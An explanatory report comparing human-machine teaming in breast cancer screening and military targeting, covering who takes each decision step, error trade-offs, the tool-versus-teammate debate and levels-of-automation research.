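# Human-machine teaming in medicine and military decisions

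## The steps of a decision and who can take them

In human-machine teaming, a person and a machine each do part of a task, and each depends on what the other does. In medicine the machine is usually software that reads scans, suggests diagnoses or ranks patients by urgency. Armed forces use related software to find objects in satellite and drone imagery and propose them for attack. Both uses are well past the pilot stage. Between July 2021 and February 2023, radiologists in Germany screened 260,739 women for breast cancer with AI support (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The Maven Smart System, the best-known American military system of this kind, has more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

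Software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends a course of action, while a person keeps the formal decision, is usually called a decision support system. The term doesn't indicate how much of the deciding that person still does. A decision has six steps: collecting information, interpreting it, recommending a course of action, deciding, acting, and checking the result. A machine can take any of these steps while a person remains formally responsible for the outcome, for example when reading a screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) or nominating a military target.

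### From mammogram to recall

In the German breast screening programme, a woman without symptoms has four images taken, two of each breast from different angles. Two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, both readers and a head radiologist discuss the case in a consensus conference. They recall the woman for more tests if the suspicion persists.

England follows much the same order. The national guidance for image readers, *Breast screening* (updated in March 2024), requires two readers to report every mammogram. When they disagree, a third reader or a small panel arbitrates. The woman hears within two weeks whether she returns to routine screening or goes to an assessment clinic. *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* sets out how clinic staff act on the recall, with further imaging, a clinical examination and, if the findings call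 for it, a needle biopsy. The last step is a check, in which readers compare their yearly figures with those of their peers and review "interval cancers", which come to light between screening rounds.

The software in the German study, Vara MG, takes over part of the interpretation. It tags examinations as normal when its model rates them as highly unsuspicious, which it did for 56.7% of the total. If a radiologist clears an examination that the model rates as highly suspicious, an alert appears with the region marked, and the radiologist must confirm or change the reading. A radiologist signs every report, but the tag may still change how they read the examination. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds on an untagged one and 99 seconds on one with an alert. Part of that gap would exist without the software because clear scans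 are quicker to read, and the researchers could not time the control group.

Other programmes have given software different steps. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, the software decided whether one radiologist or two would read a scan. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, software acted as a third reader, and any scan it scored above a preset threshold went to the consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes both set-ups.

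Software can also make the decision itself. Eisemann and colleagues used existing data to calculate what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged normal and the software alone had sent those women home. Cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than with unaided reading, slightly below the 17.6% gain they estimated for the arrangement actually in use, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. No clinic tested this, and some of the study's authors work for the manufacturer.

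### From sensor data to strike approval

A target nomination is a proposal to attack a person, object or place, made before anyone authorises the attack. *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, defines a target as any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use lethal or non-lethal means. The United States defines a target more narrowly, as an entity or object that performs a function for the threat.

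Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) follows the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps as it developed Maven through a series of exercises. Soldiers practised finding potential targets, identifying and locating them, keeping only the lawful ones, ranking these, assigning them to firing units, and firing. If the potential target is a vehicle at the edge of a wood, Maven collects the satellite image along with drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Palantir, the software company that builds the system, claims more than 150 data sources in its demonstrations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Computer vision classifies the vehicle and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst reviews the image, and if the vehicle looks military, staff nominate it as a target.

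The nomination then goes through vetting, validation, listing and prioritisation, the order that the Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* gives for managing such lists. According to Defense One (2026), a "weaponeer" matches the target with an available munition and a lawyer informs the commander of the consequences of a strike. One component of Maven also proposes a weapon for each target. Once the chain of command approves, Maven sends the target data and the fire order to an artillery unit without anyone retyping them. Analysts later examine the damage, and the system stores their assessments.

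Airstrikes take longer. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a 72-hour planning cycle, about 24 hours of which go to developing, nominating and ranking targets. Staff have done much of that work in spreadsheets and slides, and it is hard to keep the copies consistent. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list while another works from yesterday's file, the building can stay on the target list. A shared database would remove that source of error without requiring a machine to judge targets, which is one reason the case for machines is easiest to make at the collecting step.

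Machines have been able to take much later steps in the sequence for decades. The American air defence systems Patriot and Aegis, which entered service in the 1980s, could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators had switched that mode on. Policy, rather than a lack of technology, therefore keeps the decision to strike with people.

Policy does not set how long a person gets to make each decision. The 18th Airborne Corps used roughly 20 people to match the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Probasco reports that army leaders hope for a thousand decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as chosen. If 20 people divided those decisions evenly and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

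### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a machine's action. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and no one is in a position to stop it.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons ties the phrases "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" to the choice of target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), an in-the-loop weapon engages only targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. This covers "fire and forget" missiles, which need no guidance after launch. On-the-loop weapons let the operator watch and halt an engagement, while out-of-the-loop weapons, once activated, select and engage targets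 without further intervention (*Defense Primer*, 2024). The latest edition (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the definitions depend mainly on the operator's role and hardly at all on how advanced the weapon is. Under these definitions, a crude trigger that fires by itself has more autonomy than an elaborate image classifier that waits for approval.

The phrases also apply in the clinic. German radiologists are in the loop because no result goes out without a radiologist's signature. If software cleared the normal scans while a radiologist watched the list and could pull any of them back, she would be on the loop. In the calculation where nobody reads those scans, people are out of the loop.

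One system can also occupy several of these positions at once. In ScreenTrustCAD, the software sent scans to the conference without anyone's approval, but it could not recall a patient. Formal scales of automation therefore grade each step separately. The term "decision support" also needs to be broken down by step. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define a military AI decision support system by six functions: it ingests data, generates insights, lets users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares its knowledge base, and interfaces with other systems. These functions involve nearly every step except approval.

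### Counting the errors

Reading a scan and nominating a target can each go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a false alarm, such as recalling a healthy woman or nominating a civilian lorry as a missile launcher. A false negative is a miss, such as failing to recall a woman who has cancer or failing to nominate a real launcher. The figures below, for 10,000 screened women, are invented but roughly similar to those in European programmes.

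| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 60 | 150 (false positives) | 210 |
| Not recalled | 20 (false negatives) | 9,770 | 9,790 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the process catches, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy women it does not recall, here 9,770 of 9,920, or 98.5%. Most of the recalled women (150 of 210) still have no cancer, because healthy women far outnumber ill ones. The same arithmetic applies to a search for a few launchers among many thousands of vehicles.

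There is a trade-off between the two measures. If the readers lowered their threshold for recall, they might catch 68 of the 80 cancers, raising sensitivity to 85%, but false positives might rise to 400, lowering specificity to 96%. English screening manages this trade-off by dividing the work. A second reader can catch cancers the first missed. The arbitrator, as *Breast screening* notes, cannot raise sensitivity, and is there to prevent unnecessary recalls. A machine used as the second reader therefore does a different job from one used as the arbitrator, even if the software is identical.

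### Three meanings of success

Suppose that a doctor working alone gets 80 of 100 cases right, a machine working alone gets 90, and the doctor with the machine's help gets 86. This is augmentation, because the pair does better than the person alone, but the machine alone would still get more cases right. The pair would reach complementarity, which means doing better than either could alone, only if it got more than 90 right. Complementary design tries to achieve this by dividing the work so that the different strengths and errors of person and machine offset each other, but it may not succeed.

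Published claims often fail to distinguish augmentation, in which people perform better with AI than without it, from cases in which the pair also outperforms the software alone. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which AI help raised readers' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. This is augmentation. Whether the pair also beat the software is a separate question, and it matters because the same software working alone had outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists in earlier studies. The German programme's main result, 6.7 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI support against 5.7 without, is also augmentation, since no group had its scans read by software alone.

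Evidence for complementarity is more limited. Eisemann and colleagues cite an earlier study of stored images, by Leibig and colleagues, in which the software decided the cases where its confidence was high and passed the rest to radiologists. The combination did better than either alone. Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 recent works on AI decision support in *AI as Teammate or Tool?*. They found that people with AI advice sometimes did better than people alone, sometimes did better than both people alone and the AI alone, and sometimes did worse than the AI alone.

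In *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, an expert committee of the US National Academies judged that human-machine teams will not outperform people or machines working alone unless the people can predict what the system will do, trust it to the right degree, use its output to make accurate decisions, and control it in time. Two common failures are automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice from the machine or miss what it did not flag, and algorithm aversion, in which they reject correct advice.

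### Medicine and war compared

Medical and military decisions are similar in that a mistake can kill, the evidence can be unclear, such as a grey patch on an image or a shape under trees, and someone must answer for the result. *Breast screening pathway requirements* states that in England the reader "directly responsible" for results must enter them, and US defence policy requires people to select all targets.

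Time is short in both medicine and military decisions. A screening radiologist has hundreds of images to get through in a week, while a commander may have a target that is about to move. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Defense One had already drawn that conclusion from a mistaken American strike on a girls' school in Iran. The inference is plausible, but one strike cannot establish it unless investigators show which step failed and whether people would have caught the error with more time.

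Doctors can usually find out whether they were right. Further imaging and examination settle most recalls, and a biopsy helps to settle the rest. About a quarter of the recalled women in the study by Eisemann and colleagues had one. Many missed cancers later cause illness, which allowed German researchers to estimate that screening detected about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Military analysts rarely get equivalent evidence. A damage assessment can confirm that a building has collapsed without establishing who was inside, and nobody keeps a reliable count of the real targets that analysts missed. Sensitivity and specificity in the field can therefore only be guessed, because the column totals in the table above are unknown.

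Outsiders fill some of the gap, often years late. In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia. He found that civilian harm rose when the technology was introduced, and he found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This undercuts the claim that AI made those strikes more careful, but it does not show that the software caused the rise, because the number and kind of strikes could also have changed over the same period.

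Errors also differ in whether anyone can undo them. Recall is the first of two stages, so a healthy woman recalled by mistake goes through some anxious weeks and perhaps a needle biopsy before the clinic clears her. No later stage corrects a false positive that gets through strike approval.

Medical and military AI can both fail when conditions change. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps, for example, noticed their algorithms getting worse as the weather shifted, and had the developers adjust them. But military AI also faces an enemy who looks for such weaknesses on purpose, using decoys, camouflage or false data fed to the sensors. The Pentagon's directive therefore requires tests against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. Even a system that passes has been tested only against the tricks its testers thought of. An enemy may find others, so the system's accuracy last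 month is a weaker guide to next month than the same figure would be in a screening clinic.

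## Is the machine a tool or a teammate?

Some of the people who design, buy and study these systems call the machine a tool, which a person picks up, directs and puts down. Others call it a teammate, which does part of a shared job and adjusts to the people doing the rest. The choice of word matters in practice only if it leads engineers to build different machines or leads people to treat the same machine differently.

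*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, traces the split between the teammate and tool views to two American computing pioneers. J. C. R. Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960) described a machine that joins people in making decisions, much as a colleague would. Douglas Engelbart's "Augmenting Human Intellect" (1962) described instruments that extend what a person can do and stay under that person's control. The review describes Licklider's proposal as a partnership of equals, but this overstates it, because he left people to set the goals and evaluate the results.

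### What makes a teammate

The 2004 paper "Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player'", by the psychologist Gary Klein and four colleagues, begins with what people need from each other in a job that none of them can do alone. The partners have to agree to pursue a shared goal and to warn each other if they can no longer do so. Each must be able to predict roughly what the others will do, and to redirect them when circumstances change. They also need common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions that let them understand one another.

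Suppose an analyst is working with software that monitors several drone feeds, and the software moves a camera from a road to a bridge. If the software is predictable, she expected the move. If it is directable, she can send the camera back. If she and the software have common ground, it would have kept the camera on the road because it had a record that she checked the bridge ten minutes earlier.

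Coactive design, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed for robots, turns these ideas into an engineering method. The designer breaks a job into small steps and asks who could do each step alone, who could do it but not reliably, and who could only help. A step that the robot usually manages but sometimes gets wrong needs an interface that lets a person notice the failure and step in. Johnson and colleagues reduce the requirements to observability, predictability and directability. They start from interdependence, the ways each party's work relies on the other's, and on this view a very independent robot that nobody can understand or redirect may be a poor partner. The same questions apply to reading a scan. Software that marks a suspicious region lets a radiologist observe its finding, but she cannot direct it unless she can also tell it to compare the region with last year's image.

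The National Academies committee, writing for the US military in 2021, adopted the team metaphor and tried to define its limits. Under the definition it used, a team has common goals, assigned roles and members who depend on one another. A soldier's gun, helmet and map are therefore not teammates, however heavily the soldier relies on them. People who each report separately to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team either. A search dog can be a teammate, and the committee cited the rescue effort after an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, where dogs and drones worked alongside people without having to search the way a person would.

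The committee also rejected the assumption that teammates must be equal in ability, responsibility or authority. It conceded that AI in 2021 fell well short of being an effective teammate, but defended the word "teammate" as a standard to build towards.

Some systems in use today might not qualify as teammates. The third-reader software in ScreenTrustCAD, for example, contributed to the result, but it resembled a separate source of information more than a member of a team.

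### The case for calling it a tool

Critics of the word "teammate" have two complaints, one about machines and one about users. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass made the first in a 2007 paper on whether robots can be teammates. Human teammates share a goal and put some of their own needs aside for it. A robot has no needs to put aside, so in their view it lacks something that makes a teammate dependable. A machine also cannot bear blame, which matters more once something has gone wrong.

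The second complaint comes from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whom the National Academies committee quoted at length. He doubts that designers can build machines that live up to the word "teammate", and expects that users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers the terms supertools, tele-bots or active appliances, which make clear whose goals the machine serves. Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, made a shorter version of the argument in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team*. He argued that a machine, unlike a human colleague, has no feelings to consider, so only its answers matter.

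The Oxford Internet Institute adds a political reason for describing AI as a tool. This description keeps attention on people's power to question and govern technology, and the way people talk about AI affects how they design and regulate it.

Defenders of teaming reply that the critics have confused several different things. *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) uses "teamness" for the degree to which a joint result cannot be split into the person's share and the machine's share. Teamness in this sense is a property of the pair, and it can vary separately from whether the user thinks of the machine as a teammate or as human, since people say "please" to a voice assistant and afterwards describe it as an object. On this account, Shneiderman has a good argument against making machines seem human, but it is not an argument against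 studying teamness.

The reply is a better defence of the research programme than of the word "teammate". A radiologist who sees "your AI teammate" on a login screen won't have read the definition of teamness and will take the word in its everyday sense. Some researchers also use that sense in their measurements. One widely used definition of "teammate-likeness", which the committee cites from Wynne and Lyons (2018), covers how far an operator sees the machine as altruistic, benevolent and emotive. An operator who gives a machine a high score on that scale sees it in much the way Shneiderman worries about.

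The two camps are closer on control. The committee found general agreement in the teaming literature that a human should be in charge, citing Shneiderman among others. It also listed a 2005 paper by Klein, Feltovich and Woods among works that make points similar to Shneiderman's. Klein and Woods had co-written "Ten Challenges" a year earlier.

### The same word in the hospital and the headquarters

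In medicine, the proposed alternative to a machine teammate is often an autonomous machine doctor. *Beyond autonomy* (Bagci, 2026), a commentary in a radiology journal, argues that medicine needs "AI teammates" and should stop pursuing systems that diagnose and treat patients by themselves. The machine would gather data, search for patterns and write up records, while the clinician supplied context, ethical judgment and accountability.

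Bagci therefore uses "teammate" to argue for less machine independence than some developers want. In the military literature, the word usually implies more independence. The National Academies committee held that an AI system needs some autonomy to belong to a team, and that teaming matters more as autonomy grows. If a hospital and an air force both announced a policy of AI teammates, the hospital would be restricting its machines while the air force gave them more to do.

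Several of Bagci's examples would also fit the view that the machine is a tool, such as software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, or software that assembles the files for a meeting of cancer specialists. Shneiderman could call either a supertool without changing its design. Bagci also accepts full autonomy for simple, low-risk, high-volume work, such as reporting normal chest X-rays. This is role separation, in which the person and the machine handle different cases, and it needs very little teamwork.

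Armed forces have their own reasons for liking the teammate metaphor. They already work with animals, so they are used to team members that are neither human nor equal, and their tasks change as they carry them out. They also face a harder problem of control. US policy requires commanders to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the committee noted that force can follow from many kinds of AI output, including recommendations made long before anyone fires. Whether the machine is called a tool or a teammate, a person can approve the final strike and still have little grasp of the earlier steps that led to the target's nomination.

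### A sidekick instead

Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023), in *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, call the debate "quite sterile" for people who have to build things. They propose designing the machine as a sidekick, like Batman's Robin or Han Solo's Chewbacca. A sidekick does some of the work and makes the rest easier, learns what the hero prefers, and stays out of the way. They derived six design principles from more than a dozen projects. Designers should choose simplicity over clever features. The machine should take over chores that need no human thought, fit the user's existing workflow, make its limits clear, learn from feedback, and show each user only as much as that user needs.

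They applied the idea to three prototypes. ALFRED searches and summarises documents for army intelligence analysts. CHEWBACCA shows step-by-step instructions to junior navy aircraft mechanics through augmented-reality glasses. MAVERICK helps analysts find patterns in the huge volumes of data that missile defence simulators produce each week, but has no part in shooting anything down.

The sidekick is part tool and part teammate. Users can switch off its automated help whenever they like, as with a tool, but it also tracks their habits and anticipates their needs, which is more than most people ask of a tool. Bruni and colleagues had not yet compared the metaphor with other design frameworks, so it is unclear whether it yields better systems. Aptima, the company where two of them worked, holds a trademark on the name.

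Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, still debate this question. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a set of essays on it titled *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025). The word "more" is helpful because it allows for a machine that resembles a teammate in one respect and a tool in another.

### What the label does to trust and performance

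The largest direct test of whether calling a machine a "teammate" changes how people respond to it is *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate* (Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues, 2025). In this online experiment, 778 people worked in real time with a commercial language model on a task in which each side depended on the other. The researchers presented the model to some participants as a tool and to others as a teammate. People in the teammate group trusted it more and spoke to it more warmly. They also tended to rate its performance highly, though this does not establish that the pair did better work. Whichever label they were given, participants' history with AI still predicted what they thought of it.

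Other experiments have found weaker or mixed effects. In *What's in a Name?*, Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson (2026) asked 505 students to imagine that an AI, described as either a tool or a teammate, had joined their team at work. Students who read "teammate" credited the AI with more capacity to plan and act, and students who credited it with more capacity were more willing to work with it. This indirect effect raised the average willingness score by 0.13 points, but once the researchers had accounted for it, the "teammate" label lowered willingness by 0.35 points. Opposing effects like these can partly cancel out, so a simple comparison of the two groups may show little difference even when the label affects people.

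Harris-Watson told Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* that the negative effect may arise because employees feel devalued when an organisation calls software their teammate. The experiment didn't test that explanation, and the negative effect did not appear consistently in the group's other studies. In a separate comparison of the labels "teammate" and "support", with 485 students, the label had at most a marginal effect on how much capacity to act participants saw in an AI, and no effect when the newcomer was human.

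In one study, describing an AI as a teammate rather than a tool made little difference to how people saw it. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, had people imagine a working day with an AI in one of the two roles, then rate it from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate). On average, both groups placed the AI closer to a tool, with a rating of about 28 among those who had read about a tool and 31 among those who had read about a teammate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who did see the AI as a teammate reported a stronger sense of team cohesion, but this finding is weaker than it looks because the two questionnaires overlapped. The teammate questionnaire asked whether the person and the AI formed "a social unit", and the cohesion questionnaire asked whether they had a good relationship, so people who agree with one statement will tend to agree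 with the other.

Most evidence on performance instead compares a partner people believe to be an AI with one they believe to be human. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* is a useful case because a hidden person played the AI.

*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared 12 teams that thought one of their pilots was an AI with 10 teams that knew all their members were human. The paper reports that this belief affected team performance. Participants underrated the supposed AI at first, but by the third session they rated it about as highly as the human pilot. The result is only suggestive because there were few teams and a person played the AI.

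In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people played a game in which group members chose how much to contribute. The group's behavior predicted how much players cooperated, but whether a partner was labelled "AI" or "human" did not. Players with an AI-labelled partner felt slightly less pressure to conform. Users evidently don't feel they have to choose one framing, since these players called the AI trustworthy and part of the team but saw it more as a tool than as a teammate, and most would not have blamed it for a failure.

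Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), in *AI-teaming*, reviewed earlier research and found that adding an AI teammate to a human team often reduced coordination, communication and trust. Trust also tended to fall over time because people had expected too much at the start. In the piloting experiment, by contrast, trust rose over time. Both findings make sense if experience brings trust closer to what the machine can actually do, lowering it for people who expected too much and raising it for those who expected too little. This supports part of Shneiderman's warning, since a label that inflates expectations makes the later disappointment larger.

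Whether people see a machine as a tool or a teammate can depend on its social manner as well as its label. Bonny and Wynne showed people simulated conversations between a user and an AI in a phone app (*Will human-autonomy teaming (HAT) mean that AI will be viewed more as a human-like teammate than an instrumental tool?*). The more conversations participants saw, the more they rated the AI as a human-like teammate. Those who saw it as more human-like also found it more trustworthy and useful.

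Higher trust does not guarantee better decisions. Samu and colleagues describe an experiment on loan decisions in which conversational explanations made people more confident in the AI and more likely to rely on it too much. In another study they cite, on aligning medical images, a visual display of the AI's reasoning made people's judgments more accurate without changing their trust. A hospital that chose software by asking staff which system they trusted more could easily pick the worse one.

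The label experiments mainly tested students and online participants, many of whom only imagined working with an AI. Radiologists and targeting staff use the same system every day and see at least some of its mistakes. A label probably influences them less after a few months than it influenced a student reading about an AI for the first time, but none of these studies followed professionals long enough to test this.

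### Is the dispute about words?

Those who call the machine a tool and those who call it a teammate both want a person in charge, a machine whose behaviour users can predict, and a way to override it. A NATO working group, cited by the National Academies committee, asked what "meaningful human control" requires and reached almost the same list: freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to use that ability, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. These requirements are also close to Klein's, though they don't use the word "teammate".

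The disagreement has practical consequences when the machine takes the initiative or adapts to its user. The table lists design choices that consistent supporters of the two framings would make differently.

| Design choice | Teammate | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an exchange | The machine interrupts when it infers that the user needs something | The machine answers requests and sounds fixed alarms |
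| Adapting to the user | The machine estimates what each user knows and how busy they are | The machine gives every user the same output |
| Redividing the work | The machine can propose that it take over a step or hand one back | Only people change who does what |
| Handling goals | The user explains the purpose, and the machine can query an order that conflicts with it | The user specifies the task |
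| Social manner | The machine converses where this helps coordination | The machine avoids a name, a personality and other signs of a mind |

Breast screening software that adapts to its user could learn that one radiologist tends to miss faint calcium deposits late in the day, and send her more alerts after four o'clock, as a good human colleague might. But two radiologists would then see different alerts on the same scan, and the software's measured benefit would depend on who was using it and when. A hospital can test a fixed instrument once and expect similar behaviour the following month, whereas it has to keep testing an adaptive partner together with its user. Bagci accepts that consequence and wants regulators to evaluate clinicians and AI as one system.

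In targeting, how the machine handles goals has the largest consequences. Software is still a tool if it applies a fixed rule, such as raising an alarm when an analyst nominates a building that another headquarters has placed on the no-strike list. Suppose instead that a commander says the purpose is to stop supplies moving along a road, and the software suggests striking a bridge rather than the lorries. The suggestion may be good, but the software has interpreted the commander's purpose, so the staff must check that interpretation as well as the identity of the target.

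Neither framing settles some other important choices, such as whether the machine should give its opinion before or after the doctor's, which a trial called *From Tool to Teammate* examined. For a system like the one in German breast screening, with its tags and alerts, engineers who held either view would build nearly the same product. Samu and colleagues found that most current decision support is similarly passive. They argue that an active teammate would have to adapt to its context and negotiate with its user over who has authority at a given moment. Negotiating authority is the hardest requirement to reconcile with the tool view. It is also hard to reconcile with rules that reserve a diagnosis or a strike for a person, because a doctor or a commander may have no right to negotiate that authority away.

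## Dividing a decision by stage and level of automation

Most hospitals and armed forces decide in advance what people and machines will each do, rather than negotiating authority case by case. Human factors researchers call this function allocation. The oldest method compares people and machines on each ability and gives each job to whichever does it better.

### Fitts's list

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. One chapter listed what people did better than the machines of the time and what the machines did better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list. People were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively (from examples to a general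 rule) and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

A designer who applied Fitts's list literally today would not use software to read mammograms, because the list assigns finding patterns and learning from examples to humans. Fitts and his co-authors warned that they could not foresee what machines would one day do. By 1962 Fitts was calling his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

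Nehemiah Jordan pointed out a deeper problem with the list in 1963. To compare a person with a machine, a designer must describe the person's work in a machine's terms, and once that description is exact, an engineer can probably build a machine to do the work. On this view, the human column contains only work that engineers have not yet built machines to do.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of which jobs get automated. They note that industry has generally given routine work to machines and left diagnosis and planning to people. That was a fair description in 2011, but breast screening software has partly reversed the pattern. The software helps to interpret the images, while people still do the routine work of positioning each woman for the X-ray.

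### Ten levels

The list gives each job either to a person or to a machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten levels between those extremes. Later papers usually give them in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
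| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

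A human is in the loop at levels 2 to 5 and on the loop at level 6. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose a commander has 72 seconds to decide on each target and spends two minutes on a phone call. The machine would wait for the commander's approval at level 5 but attack once the time ran out at level 6.

The National Academies committee complained that people had misread the scale as a conflict between human and machine control. In Sheridan's own idea of "supervisory control", the person set the goals, monitored the system and stepped in when something went wrong.

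A single number also leaves out much of what a system does. Software that collects all the evidence but decides nothing would score low on a scale of decisions, even though everyone at later stages depends on what it collected.

### Four stages

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave each stage of a task its own level of automation. The four stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Recommending and deciding both belong to the third stage, and the model has no separate stage for checking the result.

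The table places the German screening programme and a Maven-supported artillery strike on this grid. The ratings are approximate.

| Stage | Breast screening with Vara MG | Strike on a vehicle with Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Low: staff take the same four images of every woman | High: the software brings together satellite, drone, radar and signals data |
| Analysing information | High: the software rates each examination and marks suspicious regions | High: computer vision classifies the vehicle, and an analyst reviews the image |
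| Selecting a decision | Low to medium: tags and alerts point towards an answer, and radiologists decide on recall | Medium: the software proposes a weapon, staff nominate the target and commanders approve the strike |
| Carrying out the decision | Low: staff arrange and perform the further tests | High until the order reaches the gun crew: the software transmits the target data and the fire order |

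Two systems can both have a human in the loop and still differ at every stage before approval. For example, two targeting systems might both need a commander's approval to fire. In one, analysts choose where to point the drones, search the images and agree on a ranking, while the software only stores the list. In the other, the software steers the drones, classifies what they see, discards the low-scoring objects, and shows the commander one target with one weapon.

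The commander using the second system sees only what remains after several rounds of filtering. She may be able to reject a civilian lorry that the software mistook for a missile launcher, but she can't notice a real launcher that the software discarded, or one on a road where it never sent a drone. The German radiologists, by contrast, still open the examinations tagged normal, so they have a chance to see a cancer that the software missed.

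### What more automation does

A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues is the best-known attempt to measure the effects of moving up this grid. They gathered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, and counted a design as more automated if the machine worked at a higher level within a stage, took on a later stage, or both.

Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects in a usable form, so the researchers worked with rankings. They ranked the designs in each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties, and calculated Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, the formula is

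τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs in which the more automated design scored higher and D is the number in which it scored lower. Three designs make three pairs. If the score rises with every step up in automation, τ is 3/3, or 1. If two pairs go that way and one goes the other, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

More automation was associated with better routine performance (average τ of 0.51 across 16 experiments) but worse performance when the machine failed and people had to take over (−0.34 across nine experiments). People also reported lower workload (−0.24), a borderline result, and had poorer situation awareness (−0.29), meaning their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next. Results for both measures conflicted across experiments. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that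 findings on workload in partly automated cars are also mixed.

The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared a machine that only helped analyse information with one that also helped choose an action. In those experiments, τ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for taking over after a failure. The researchers therefore advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a takeover matters.

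The evidence for that advice is weaker than a figure of −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured takeover performance. Kendall's tau also measures the direction of differences but not their size, so a one-second delay counts as much as a crash. In the takeover tests, the machine broke down completely and people had to do its job by hand. Software that tags a cancer as normal, however, is still running, and nothing prompts the radiologist to take over.

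*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports one of the 18 experiments, in which the danger arose at a different stage. People recovered less well from automation failures when the machine had been carrying out the actions. When the machine selected the options, people had a lower workload and better situation awareness, though performance improved only slightly. When person and machine drew up the options together, performance was worse than when either did so alone.

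A targeting experiment supports leaving the last step to a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task this way than under full automation. A fast response is a sign that the pilot is still paying attention, but it doesn't show that he would refuse to fire at a target the computer had misidentified.

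Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the pattern found by Onnasch and colleagues applies to professionals. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. In the other four, more automation improved routine performance for airline pilots, made no difference for air traffic controllers or one group of military personnel, and made it worse for another military group. Of these four, only the experiment with controllers tested a takeover, and it found no effect. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own study of licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator, more automation left routine performance unchanged and improved situation awareness.

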